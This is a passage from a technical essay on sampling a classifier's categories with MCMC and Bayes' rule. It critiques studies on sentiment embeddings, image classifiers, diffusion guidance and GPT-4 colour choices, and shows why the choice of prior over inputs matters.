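
p(s | positive) = p(positive | s) p(s) / p(positive).

The denominator is the same for every s, so the sampler never has to calculate it, which is why Liang and Acuna chose MCMC. The prior over inputs, p(s), is how common each embedding is before the classifier's output is considered. It varies between embeddings, so it can't be left out.

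In their paper, this equation is printed with p(ω), the probability of the verdict, in place of p(s). This is evidently a slip, since they call the formula Bayes' rule. But if the equation is taken literally, the two p(ω) terms cancel and the prior disappears, and they don't state elsewhere which prior they used. They ran the sampler in Pyro, a software library for probability models. According to its documentation, the user must supply either a model or a function that gives the potential energy at each point. Either one implies some prior, even if it is flat.

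Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, also ran the No-U-Turn sampler in Pyro on some of their image classifiers, and they state the prior openly by specifying a distribution of inputs for every experiment. They point out that one can alter an arbitrary picture until a classifier gives any desired probability, but the resulting picture may be one that would hardly ever occur.

### A classifier with one input

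A classifier with a single input shows how much depends on the prior. The calculations here are not from Liang and Acuna's paper. Let the classifier be logistic with slope a:

p(positive | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−as)).

With a flat prior, the target is this curve. It rises from 0 to 1 and then stays near 1 forever, so the area under it is infinite and no stationary distribution exists. A chain that reaches the positive side wanders without settling. With random steps of standard deviation 1 and the Barker rule, it is typically about 70 units from its starting point after 10,000 trials and about 700 units after a million. The average of the samples therefore depends mainly on when the researcher stopped. The No-U-Turn sampler has the same problem, because its simulated path never turns back on a level surface and grows until the software cuts it off.

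The same thing would happen in an ordinary MCMCP task if the classifier chose between two inputs in proportion to p(positive | s). At slope 1, it would pick s = 10 over s = 5 on 50.2% of trials. A person choosing the better giraffe would reject one with an absurdly long neck, but this classifier would never reject an input because its s was too high.

A bell-shaped prior does give the chain somewhere to settle.

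| Slope of the classifier | Prior over inputs | Centre of the positive samples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre 0, s.d. 1 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 2 | centre 0, s.d. 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 5 | centre 0, s.d. 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Infinite (a sharp step) | centre 0, s.d. 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | centre 0, s.d. 2 | 1.21 | 1.59 |
| 1 | centre 0, s.d. 10 | 7.85 | 6.19 |
| 1 | centre −3, s.d. 1 | −2.14 | 0.95 |

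With the standard normal prior of the first four rows, the centre can't exceed 0.80, however steep the classifier is. At its steepest, the classifier is a sharp step that keeps only the positive half of the bell curve, and the average of that half is 0.80. The last three rows use the same classifier, but the recovered centre ranges from −2.14 to 7.85. In the last row, the classifier gives an input at the centre of its supposed positive category only an 11% chance of being positive.

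The slope of the log probability, which the sampler follows, helps to explain this. For a standard normal prior it is

a · p(negative | s) − s.

The first term comes from the classifier and pushes samples towards positive inputs. It is never larger than a, and it shrinks towards zero as the classifier's probability that the input is positive approaches one. The second term comes from the prior and pulls samples back towards zero, more strongly the further away they are. Once an input is clearly positive, only the prior affects where the samples go.

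The two pairs of bell-shaped categories in the first section, centred at ±1 and ±2, both produce a logistic classifier with slope 2. With a standard normal prior, this classifier gives a positive centre of 0.61 in both cases, when the true values are 1 and 2. The correct prior is the actual mixture of the two categories, and with it Bayes' rule would recover each centre exactly. But a researcher who knew that mixture would already know most of what the sampler is meant to find.

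In 100 dimensions the classifier affects the samples even less. If its output depends only on a weighted sum of the 100 numbers and the prior is standard normal, the samples differ from the prior along only one direction. The limit of 0.80 also applies to more complicated networks. If such a network gives "positive" an average probability of one half under this prior, the mean of the positive samples is at most 0.80 from the origin, while a typical sample is about 10 from it.

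The AUC is also less informative about the samples than it appears, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks reviews. Doubling the slope leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged but moves the centre from 0.41 to 0.61. An overconfident network would therefore produce samples further from neutral. Liang and Acuna do not report whether the network's probabilities were accurate, for example whether reviews given an 80% chance of being positive were positive 80% of the time.

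### Why a larger network doesn't remove the problem

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number drives the probability of one class towards 1, much as in the logistic classifier. If that class is "positive" over a whole range of directions, a flat prior again gives an infinite total.

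Liang and Acuna don't state which units their network used, but bounded units would not have helped. If the outputs of the last hidden layer are bounded, p(positive | s) can't fall below some minimum above zero, even for absurd inputs. The integral of that minimum over an unlimited space is also infinite. Hein and colleagues show that networks built from bump-shaped functions centred on the training data become almost completely unsure far from the data. This is more sensible for a classifier, but a constant probability of one half still gives a flat-prior chain no probability distribution to converge to.

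*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a different remedy, adding an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. If the probability of "positive" then fell quickly enough with distance from that data, a chain with a flat prior would settle. But its samples would partly reflect how the designers had shaped the extra class, which would act as a prior.

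The classifier itself might supply the prior, p(s). A typical network computes a raw score for each label, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) proposes treating each exponentiated score as proportional to the joint probability of the input and the label. The sum of the exponentiated scores is then proportional to p(s). *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) applies the same construction to text classifiers.

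Ordinary training on labels doesn't determine this p(s), however, because adding the same amount to every score at a given input leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Suppose one network gives "positive" a score of s and "negative" a score of 0, and another gives them s − s²/2 and −s²/2. Both are logistic classifiers with slope 1, so they give the same label probabilities for every input. But the strength of a positive input is e^s in the first network, which grows without limit, and e^(s − s²/2) in the second, which is a bell curve centred at 1. Training can distinguish the two only if it fits the distribution of the inputs as well as their labels.

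### Checking the positive samples

Liang and Acuna first checked whether the chain had converged. The autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between samples a given number of steps apart, dropped sharply after one step in all 100 dimensions. Under a flat prior over an unlimited space, samples would have stayed strongly correlated for much longer, so their prior was probably not of that kind. The quick drop is good evidence that the chain moved freely within the region it explored, but it can't show whether the chain missed other regions. One would also expect a quick drop if the target distribution were little more than a standard normal prior, which is easy to sample.

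Projected onto the directions of greatest variation, the positive and negative samples had only slightly different distributions. A standard normal prior would also explain this. With that prior and a classifier of the kind described above, the centres of the two categories would be at most 1.6 apart, while two samples from the same category would typically be about 14 apart.

The main external check used a dictionary of 6,789 words labelled positive or negative, and measured the average distance between each word's embedding and the samples. These were some of the most extreme words:

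| Word | Label in the dictionary | Distance from positive samples | Distance from negative samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive | 0.4888 | 0.5191 |
| unforgettable | positive | 0.4895 | 0.5186 |
| devilish | negative | 0.4901 | 0.5162 |
| amazing | positive | 0.4907 | 0.5165 |
| hopelessly | negative | 0.5117 | 0.4773 |
| substandard | negative | 0.5126 | 0.4754 |
| dreadfully | negative | 0.5131 | 0.4768 |

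The ordering makes sense. Nine of the ten words closest to the positive samples are labelled positive, and all ten of the furthest are labelled negative. The exception, "devilish", is also among the ten words furthest from the negative samples, as is "uncompromising", which the dictionary also labels negative. The fault may lie in the dictionary rather than the sampler, since a film critic could use either word as praise.

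But the closest and furthest words differ by only 0.024 in their distance from the positive samples. The paper doesn't name the distance measure, but judging by the values, it seems to be based on angles, with 0 for the same direction, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for the opposite direction. If it is half of one minus the cosine of the angle, a standard normal prior and a classifier based on a weighted sum would keep every average distance between about 0.46 and 0.54, as all the published values are. On this scale, only about 59% of the positive samples would point even slightly towards "wonderful", the word closest to them.

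Over the whole dictionary, the correlation between a word's distance from the positive samples and its positive label was −0.4. Liang and Acuna report it as significant at p < 0.001, but with 6,789 words even a correlation of 0.04 would reach that level. If the distances are roughly bell-shaped, a random positive word is closer to the samples than a random negative one about three times in four. This is well above chance, though far short of the 95.3% that the classifier achieved on whole reviews. The network learned from averages over many words, so single words are unlike its training inputs, which may account for some of the shortfall.

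The test also lacks a baseline. Liang and Acuna could have put each word's embedding directly into the classifier and correlated the output probability with the dictionary's labels. For a classifier based on a weighted sum, with a standard normal prior, the centre of the positive samples lies in the direction of the weights. Ranking words by their average angle to the samples would then give the same order as ranking them by their angle to the weights, so the 10,000 samples would add no information. A correlation of −0.4 therefore confirms that the network learned something about sentiment, but not that the sampler recovered the right distribution.

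### Female and male names

Liang and Acuna wanted to detect bias, so they compared words associated with women, such as "Alice" and "aunt", with words associated with men, such as "John" and "uncle". The female words were significantly further from the positive samples than the male words. Liang and Acuna describe the result as relatively minor because the embeddings came from film reviews.

Female names may be further than male names from the positive samples because of a real association in the reviews, for instance if critics mentioned women more often in connection with bad films. But the comparison covers only the positive samples. If the distance measure depends on the length of an embedding as well as its direction, female names could be further from the negative samples too, and the result would have nothing to do with sentiment. Moving the centre of the prior towards the male names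 would also bring the samples closer to them, even if the classifier ignored gender.

A more direct test, which requires no prior, would replace "John" with "Alice" in a review and compare the classifier's probabilities for the two versions. In a 200-word review, changing one name would move the average embedding by 1/200 of the distance between the two names' embeddings, so even a clear difference between the names might hardly affect the classification.

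### Samples that nobody can read

Liang and Acuna's samples are lists of 100 numbers, so a researcher can't check them by looking, as with a sampled giraffe. They acknowledge that it is almost impossible to turn a list back into a film review. A review's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings, which discards word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same embedding. Many lists probably correspond to no review at all. If the words in a 200-word review were independent draws, the standard deviation of their average would be about 14 times smaller than that of single words, so reviews would occupy a small part of the space. A prior that is too wide would place nearly all the samples outside that part, where nobody has tested the classifier.

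A simple alternative would avoid both problems. The 25,000 reviews are already a sample from a reasonable prior, so a researcher could draw reviews from this set with probability proportional to p(positive | s). By Bayes' rule, the draws would be a sample from the network's category of positive reviews, and every one would be readable. This method could not find strange inputs outside the collection, as the sampler might, but it would show what typical members of the category look like.

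### Later work with whole sentences

Later researchers have run chains over sentences. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, wanted to generate text with a chosen sentiment, not to study a classifier, but their method supplies the missing prior. It gives each sentence X a strength of

p_fluent(X) · p(positive | X)^α.

The first factor comes from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and is high for well-formed English. The second comes from a sentiment classifier. When α = 1, multiplying the two factors follows Bayes' rule, with BERT as the prior over inputs. A larger α gives the classifier more influence. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) uses Shakespearean sentences, which should be both fluent and early modern in style, to explain the same multiplication.

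At each step, the program hides one word, BERT proposes a replacement, and the program accepts or rejects the new sentence. BERT's proposals aren't symmetric, so the program applies the Hastings correction.

Mireshghallah and colleagues then checked the sentences with a second classifier that was not used in the sampling. In one task, the chain generated new text after a short opening such as "the chicken". In another, it started from a real customer review and reversed the sentiment, with a penalty for each word changed. Each percentage is the share of sentences that a classifier labeled with the intended sentiment.

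| Text | Classifier used in sampling | Outside classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New text, length 12 | 94% | 65% |
| New text, length 20 | 96% | 66% |
| New text, length 50 | 94% | 69% |
| Revised reviews, more weight on sentiment | 98% | 90% |
| Revised reviews, more weight on few changes | 95% | 83% |
| Revisions written by people | 84% | 86% |

Half of the new texts were meant to be positive and half negative, so an outside classifier that guessed would agree with 50% of them. The classifier used here agreed with 65 to 69%, so it often disagreed about texts that the first network treats as clearly positive or negative. These disagreements would be worth reading closely in a study of the first network's category. They don't show which network is wrong, and the human ratings can't settle that because people judged only how fluent the texts were.

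The two classifiers agree much more on revised reviews than on new sentences. The chains that revise reviews stay close to real customer reviews, the kind of text the first classifier was trained on, while BERT's prior covers a much wider range of fluent English. Reviews also contain obvious opinion words to reverse, so the tasks differ in more than their priors. Readers can still inspect the new sentences. One of those written to be negative reads "the chicken was growling and beginning to feel a little sick", which is clearly unhappy but nothing like a negative restaurant review.

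## Image classifiers and the pictures they assign to a class

Researchers can look at a picture sampled from a vision network's category, which they couldn't do with the sentiment classifier's lists of 100 numbers. But without a prior over inputs, the picture may contain nothing recognisable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an example from a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A program started from random pixels and repeatedly changed them to raise the network's "bell pepper" output. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained noise.

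That program was an optimiser, but a sampler with a flat prior would do no better. Pixel values are limited, so a flat prior over pictures has a finite total, unlike the one over embeddings. But almost all possible pictures are noise. Suppose noise outnumbers recognisable handwritten digits by 10¹⁰⁰ to one. Even if a classifier gives each noise picture only a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3, noise will outnumber digits among the sampled 3s by about 10⁹⁴ to one.

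Real networks are often much more confident about noise than that. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, sampled the outputs of two-class image networks over the whole input space. Two common types of network gave most unrecognisable pictures a very negative score, which means they confidently assigned those pictures to one of the two classes. A flat-prior sample of that class would therefore be almost entirely noise.

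### Multiplying an image model by a classifier

The remedy is the product from Bayes' rule, p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is now a model of realistic images and p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for class y. Nguyen and colleagues explore this product with Langevin steps, which follow the slope of the log probability and add noise:

new x = x + ε₁ · slope of log p(y|x) + ε₂ · slope of log p(x) + noise with standard deviation ε₃.

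The first term moves the picture towards the class, the second moves it towards realistic images, and the third keeps the chain exploring.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, obtained the second slope from a network trained to remove noise from its input. If R(x) is the network's cleaned-up version of x, and the training noise had a small variance σ², then (R(x) − x)/σ² approximates the slope of log p(x). This slope gives the direction in which to change a picture to make it more realistic, but not the value of p(x).

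Sampling the product correctly requires ε₁ = ε₂ = ε₃²/2. With other values and small steps, the chain samples a distribution proportional to

p(y|x)^(2ε₁/ε₃²) · p(x)^(2ε₂/ε₃²),

so the weights act like choice exponents, one for the classifier and one for the prior. In their best version, the 2016 researchers ran the chain over the 4,096 input numbers of an image generator. They gave the class a weight of 1 and the prior a weight of 0.00001, and set the noise to 10⁻¹⁷. Taken at face value, these settings raise the classifier's probability to a power of about 10³⁴. The noise is so small that adding it to a number near 1 changes nothing in ordinary computer arithmetic.

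This procedure is therefore close to optimisation, although it produced realistic and varied pictures for all 1,000 categories. To show the variety within a class, the researchers ran ten chains of 200 steps and removed every picture the classifier gave a probability below 0.97. The remaining pictures show several things the network confidently assigns to the class, but not how common each is within it.

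Later work has also given the classifier more weight than the prior. *TR0N* (2023) notes that equal weights correspond to Bayesian inference but reports better results with unequal ones. However, the extra weight produces caricatures of the class. In the earlier example of a logistic classifier with slope 1 and a standard normal prior, the most probable positive input is 0.40. Raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power moves that input to 1.63.

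### What the missing accept-or-reject step costs

Langevin proposals are biased towards higher probability, so they aren't symmetric. The full algorithm corrects for this by accepting or rejecting each proposal. That requires the ratio of p(x) at the two pictures, which a noise-removing network can't provide. Nguyen and colleagues therefore accept every step, and they acknowledge that the chain then samples a slightly different distribution unless the steps shrink towards zero.

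The difference isn't always slight, as a calculation that is not in their paper shows. For a bell-shaped category with standard deviation τ, an uncorrected chain with the right weights and noise of standard deviation s has a stationary variance of

τ² / (1 − s²/4τ²).

With s = 1, the samples have a standard deviation of 1.15 for a category whose true standard deviation is 1, and 1.09 for one whose true value is 0.6, so the two categories look almost equally wide. If the true value is 0.5, the chain overshoots the centre so far on every step that the samples spread without limit. Rejecting some steps would have prevented this, and a high rejection rate would have shown the researcher that the steps were too long. Without rejections, a chain can drift into pictures to which neither the prior nor the classifier gives high probability.

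### Sampling at a chosen level of confidence

In Bayes-TrEx, Booth and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the accept-or-reject step. They run the chain over a generator's input numbers, whose probability is known exactly. They look for inputs on which the classifier has a chosen confidence, rather than sampling all the inputs it assigns to a class in proportion to the probability it gives that class. The chosen confidence might be 100% for "coat", or 50% each for "1" and "7".

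Pictures with exactly the chosen confidence may be so rare that a chain never lands on one, so the researchers accept near misses. For a target of 100%, a picture with confidence f gets a strength of

p(x) · exp(−(1 − f)² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.05.

A picture with a confidence of 0.9 keeps 14% of its prior weight, and one with 0.8 keeps 0.03%. Under Bayes' rule, they would keep 90% and 80%. The samples therefore represent only the members of the class to which the classifier assigns high confidence.

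The method can find a classifier's errors if researchers remove a class from the prior and then sample inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to that class, since every such sample is misclassified. For some experiments, the researchers used computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. They knew exactly what each picture contained because it was drawn from a list of objects. For others, they trained generators on handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, leaving out the class in question.

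| Prior over inputs | Class requested | What the samples showed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes without spheres | One sphere | A scene of cylinders and cubes, with 97.1% confidence in a sphere |
| Scenes with cones but no cubes | A cube | Cones taken for cubes |
| Digits other than 1 | 1 | Some thin 8s |
| Digits other than 4 | 4 | Certain styles of 6 and 9 |
| Clothing other than bags | Bag | Chunky shoes |

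In the first case, the researchers traced the error to a small red cylinder. When they removed it from the scene, the network's confidence in a sphere fell to 0.1%. This is strong evidence that the cylinder caused the error, whether or not the chain had converged.

The frequency of each kind of error is less certain. The chains had 500 samples for the scenes and 2,000 for the other pictures, and the researchers chose these lengths based on how much computation they required and how good the results were. An average confidence close to the target shows that the samples lie in the right region, but not that they cover it. Booth and colleagues leave estimating coverage to future work.

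Sampling also found kinds of ambiguous digits that were missing from a set of real pictures. Only 12 of 10,000 test digits were ambiguous to the classifier, and they covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. The chains found ambiguous pictures for 38 pairs, but they used a generator that draws blurry digits. With a second generator that draws sharper digits, the chains rarely found ambiguous pictures. Either they moved poorly through the second generator's space, or sharp digits are seldom ambiguous to the classifier.

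To find out which, Booth and colleagues trained a new classifier to give equal probability to each digit and the next, so that it rated every 0 as equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. With the sharper generator, the chains then found ambiguous pictures for all ten pairs. The researchers conclude that the chains had been working and that few realistic digits are ambiguous to the original classifier.

The test is a good idea, but it was much easier than the original task. With the planted classifier, about one digit in ten is a correct answer for a given pair. With the original classifier, judging by the 12 test pictures, the share is about one in 10,000, even for the pairs that occur at all. A chain could pass this test and still miss a region a thousand times smaller. A classifier trained to be uncertain only about one rare style of 7 would match the original task more closely.

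The researchers also compared two digit classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers, one of which had been adapted to handwriting with unlabelled examples. The adapted network was more accurate on handwritten digits overall, at 71% against 61%. But on 100 high-confidence samples from each network, labelled by hand, the adapted network was correct on 72% and the unadapted one on 80%. Booth and colleagues take this as a sign that the adapted network is overconfident. However, an eight-point gap between two sets of 100 would often arise by chance, even if all the samples were independent.

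### Classifiers that supply their own prior

A classifier can supply the missing prior if its training is designed for this. Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, start from a rearrangement of Bayes' rule. When the two classes are equally common,

p(x|positive) = [p(positive|x) / p(negative|x)] · p(x|negative).

Labels determine the positive category if the distribution of the negatives is known. This resolves the ambiguity in the first section, where two pairs of categories had the same log odds of 2x. If the negatives follow a bell curve centred at −1 with variance 1, multiplying that curve by e^(2x) gives a positive category centred at +1. If they follow one centred at −2 with variance 2, the positive category is centred at +2.

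Jin and colleagues start with random noise from a known distribution as the reference. They generate pictures that the current classifier accepts, add them to the training set as negatives, retrain the classifier and repeat. Each round makes the classifier reject more of the unrealistic pictures it used to accept, until the pictures generated with it are hard to tell from real members of the class.

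*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* builds the prior into the network's scores. Ordinary training leaves an input's total score undetermined, so the researchers added a second training goal that raises the total for real photographs and lowers it for pictures that a Langevin chain draws from the network. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network trained with both goals was right 92.9% of the time, compared with about 93.6% for the same design without the second goal.

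The researchers repeated the bell pepper experiment with cars. Starting from noise, they changed pixels until each network assigned more than 90% confidence to the car class. The ordinary network reached that level on unstructured noise, whereas the pictures for the retrained network developed car features. This test used optimisation, but it shows that the second goal had removed many of the noise pictures that a flat prior would have allowed.

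The resulting p(x) is still a rough guide to realism. It was higher for a photograph like those in the training data than for a picture of a house number in 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Glow, a generative model that can calculate p(x) exactly, assigned the photograph a higher probability in only 5% of pairs, even though it had been trained on similar photographs.

The chain was not an exact sampler either. It multiplied the slope by 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which corresponds to an exponent of 20,000 by the formula above. Training also broke down regularly, and the researchers had to restart it with different settings. More basically, retraining produces a different classifier, so its images of cars show what the new network has learned. A researcher who wants to examine a network already in use still needs an external prior.

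### Diffusion models as the prior

Researchers now often take that prior from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Like the noise-removing networks of 2016, it learns to remove noise, but it does so at every noise level. In classifier guidance, each step also changes the picture to raise the probability that a classifier gives the intended class. The method usually has no accept-or-reject step. Many versions also apply a classifier trained on clean pictures to an estimate of the finished picture, which adds a further approximation.

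Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used guidance to generate pictures of digits on a network's category boundary. Some pictures were meant to leave one classifier undecided between two digits, and others to make one classifier answer "3" while another answered "7". The researchers showed 20,000 pictures to 400 people, who named the digit they saw. After excluding 154 people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 116,715 answers to 19,943 pictures, or about six per picture.

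On average, people mostly named one or both of the two intended digits for close to 80% of the pictures. That figure includes pictures on which nearly everyone agreed, so it shows that guidance produced the intended kinds of digit but not that people found the pictures ambiguous. The criterion for ambiguity was also lenient, since each of the two digits needed only 10% of the answers. If a picture had six answers, one dissenter was enough.

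A better test of whether the network shares people's boundaries is whether its uncertainty about a picture predicts how much people disagree about it. For one of the networks, the correlation was 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained the network on people's answers. The first correlation may be low partly because all the pictures were meant to be difficult. Even so, these results give more support to using guided diffusion to find pictures that divide people than to treating a standard network's boundary as an estimate of people's.

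A companion study on faces, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), illustrates why the prior matters. Guidance alone produced expressions that participants struggled to recognise, so the researchers added a second round of diffusion to make the faces more natural. This helps participants but can change the classifier's output, so the finished picture should be run through the classifier again to check that it is still on the boundary.

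### What a realistic prior hides

The main objection to image priors is that they hide the unrealistic pictures that a classifier accepts. The noisy bell pepper belongs to the network's category, but a sampler with a good prior will never show it. A prior can also hide faults in how a classifier handles realistic pictures. Suppose one classifier detects daisies, giving pictures with a daisy a probability of 0.99 and all others 0.01, while a faulty one responds to grass in the same way. If the prior draws grass whenever it draws a daisy and at no other time, the two classifiers will agree on every picture it draws, and no amount of sampling can tell them apart.

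If a tenth of the prior's pictures contain daisies and a tenth, independently, contain grass, then 92% of the faulty classifier's samples will show grass and only 10% will show daisies. For the correct classifier, the figures are reversed. *UNBOX* (2026), which optimises text prompts instead of sampling, reports a similar fault in a classifier whose "daisy" output depended more on background vegetation than on the flower.

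The usual reply to the objection is that the prior should match the inputs the system will meet. A program that sorts holiday photographs rarely receives static, so how it classifies static hardly matters. Booth and colleagues choose the prior explicitly and keep it separate from the classifier's training data, which let them add cones that the network had never seen. The reply works less well when people can submit pictures designed to fool the system. Those pictures may look unlike anything in the training data, so searching for them requires a much broader prior.

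A feature in the samples may also come from the prior rather than the classifier, a worry that Nguyen and colleagues raise in their survey. If the samples are correctly weighted, a researcher can check this by dividing the feature's frequency among the samples by its frequency in the prior, as with the generators steered by people's choices. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the classifier's average probability for pictures with the feature, divided by its average for all pictures. In the example, the faulty classifier gives a ratio of 9.2 for grass and 1 for daisies. The comparison fails if the researcher gives the classifier extra weight, because this exaggerates the ratio by an unknown amount.

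Planting a cue would test the whole procedure, because the researcher would know which ratio should be high. The survey describes an optimiser that passed a simpler test of this kind. Researchers trained a network on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the pictures that most strongly activated it also had swapped colours, so the image prior had not hidden the fault.

The survey also shows how to investigate a cue that nobody added on purpose. When the researchers optimised pictures for the caption "a bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches without birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and erased the bird, and the captioning network still included a bird in its caption.

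## GPT-4 and other language models as the chooser

Sentiment and image classifiers output probabilities that researchers can use directly, but users of commercial language models often see only written answers. In January 2024, Zhu and colleagues therefore returned to binary choices, with GPT-4 making the choices instead of a person. They gave it two colours, each described by its hue, saturation and lightness values, and asked which better matched chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell or lavender. They took the words and the human data for comparison from the slider experiment by Harrison and colleagues.

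### Four ways of asking about a colour

The researchers compared four methods, all at temperature 1, so the software drew each answer with the probability the model gave it. In direct prompting, GPT-4 wrote a colour code for the word. In direct sampling, it answered whether a random colour matched the word, and the researchers kept the colours that got a "yes". In MCMC, it was given two colour codes in random order and answered "A" or "B". In Gibbs sampling, it was given two of the three numbers in a colour code and filled in the third.

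For MCMC, 90% of proposals were small variations on the current colour and the other 10% came from anywhere in the colour space. Each of the three sampling methods ran four times per word, for 500 steps each time. Gibbs sampling typically reached an R̂ of 1.1 within ten steps. MCMC was slower, as it had been with people.

The small variations had a variance of 30 in each dimension, a standard deviation of about 5.5 units, whereas Harrison and colleagues used a standard deviation of 30. If a colour category is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 15 units in each dimension, successive samples under the ratio rule have a correlation of about 0.97, so a chain of 500 choices is equivalent to about eight independent samples. The large jumps hardly help, because only about one of the 50 in each chain would land inside the category.

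The researchers compared GPT-4 with people by dividing the colour space into 1,800 bins (18 for hue, ten each for saturation and lightness) and calculating the Hellinger distance between the two sets of samples. This distance is 0 if both sets have the same share of samples in every bin and 1 if they have no bin in common. The numbers in parentheses give the distance between the most common colours, in a unit the paper doesn't state. The last row is a simple average not given in the paper.

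| Word | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | MCMC | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 (9.2) | 0.96 (4.6) | 0.85 (4.0) | 0.95 (7.7) |
| Lemon | 1.00 (13.5) | 0.99 (5.0) | 0.95 (3.2) | 1.00 (9.3) |
| Strawberry | 0.80 (5.1) | 0.93 (5.5) | 0.93 (4.7) | 0.93 (9.1) |
| Grass | 1.00 (6.3) | 0.99 (5.9) | 0.98 (5.5) | 0.99 (6.5) |
| Eggshell | 0.98 (3.7) | 1.00 (4.9) | 0.96 (5.7) | 0.87 (3.6) |
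| Lavender | 1.00 (5.4) | 0.87 (3.8) | 0.81 (5.8) | 0.97 (3.6) |
| Average | 0.96 (7.2) | 0.96 (5.0) | 0.91 (4.8) | 0.95 (6.6) |

MCMC came closest to the human distribution for four of the six words. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two methods that adapt to earlier answers, MCMC and Gibbs sampling, do significantly better than the other two. The table supports this for MCMC, though the margins for lemon and grass are tiny, but not for Gibbs sampling, which did about as well as direct sampling on the distributions and worse on the most common colours. For lavender, MCMC's distribution was the closest of the four methods to the human one, but its most common colour was the furthest from the human one, so at least one of the two measures reflects agreement poorly.

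### What perfect agreement would score

MCMC's distances of 0.81 to 0.98 look as though GPT-4's colours have almost nothing to do with people's. But the measure would be well above zero even if the two agreed perfectly. The formula printed in the paper is equivalent to

H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two sets of samples in bin i. This is the square of the Hellinger distance, so the table presumably gives squares, although the text calls them distances.

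The following values are what the comparison would give on average if GPT-4 and people had exactly the same category and the samples were independent. They are not from the paper. The human data for each word come from five chains of 30 steps, or about 150 colours.

| Category that both share | Samples compared | H² | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all 1,800 bins | 500 and 500 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Even over all 1,800 bins | 500 and 150 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
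| Even over 100 bins | 500 and 500 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Even over 100 bins | 500 and 150 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Bell-shaped, but one set averaged in groups of ten | Unlimited | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With 500 samples in 1,800 bins, most bins are empty, and two sets of samples from the same distribution mostly fall in different bins. Colour categories cover far fewer bins, so their minimum is lower, but the correlation between successive samples raises it.

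The last row reflects a problem with the human data. Harrison and colleagues averaged ten slider responses at each step (Zhu and colleagues say five), which makes the human distribution much narrower than any one person's category. A chooser that had the same category as people and followed the ratio rule exactly would score 0.56 against this distribution with groups of ten, or 0.36 with groups of five.

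The number and spread of the samples also affect the comparison between methods. If a category fills 100 bins, about 28 of 500 random colours fall inside it. Direct sampling would then score 0.58 even if every "yes" were correct, compared with 0.17 for 500 independent samples. Direct prompting is at a disadvantage if its answers don't vary. If GPT-4 gave the same code every time and people's samples were spread evenly over 20 bins, direct prompting would score 0.78 for a colour in one of those bins and 1.00 for a colour just outside them.

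Most of the published distances are above these minimums, so GPT-4's samples probably differed from people's. But the measure can't show by how much, because a distance near 1 could mean that GPT-4's samples for grass were red or just a slightly different green from people's. It would have helped if the paper had also reported two baselines, the distance between separate human chains for the same word and the distance between GPT-4's samples for one word and people's for another.

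### Whether a colour code works as a colour

People saw coloured patches, while GPT-4 read codes such as "270, 50, 80". It could have learned from text which codes go with which colour words, and there is evidence that it did so for another notation, the six-character hex codes used on web pages. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), people and language models chose one of 15 names for each colour, which the models read as a hex code. GPT-4's names did not match people's perfectly, but when the prompt was in Russian, it separated lighter from darker blues, as Russian speakers do. It probably could not have done this if it treated the codes as arbitrary strings.

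Even so, the distance between two codes does not always match how different the colours look. Every code with a lightness of 0 is black, whatever its hue. The lightest tenth of the space, which contains many plausible eggshell colours, has 180 bins of pale shades. A person barely notices a change of hue there, but it changes the number given to GPT-4 and the bin used to calculate the Hellinger distance.

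A researcher could test whether the notation matters by giving GPT-4 the same pairs of colours in two notations. If its choices changed, the chain's samples would reflect the numbers used to write the colours as well as GPT-4's category of strawberry colours.

Models that accept images could be shown the patches directly, but their answers also depend on more than the colour. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that such models agree well with people on typical colours but much less on others, and name the same colour differently depending on the object. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) reports that newer language models match people's colour-word associations better than older ones. The newer models still do relatively poorly on words for impressions and emotions, so strawberries and lemons are among the easier cases.

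### What temperature does to the ratio rule

Two of the method's three assumptions are that the chooser has a stable category and no memory of earlier trials. Both are easier to meet with a language model than with a person. The model's weights don't change during the experiment, and each prompt in the colour study contains only the current pair, so GPT-4 had no memory of earlier trials if the researchers sent each prompt as a separate conversation.

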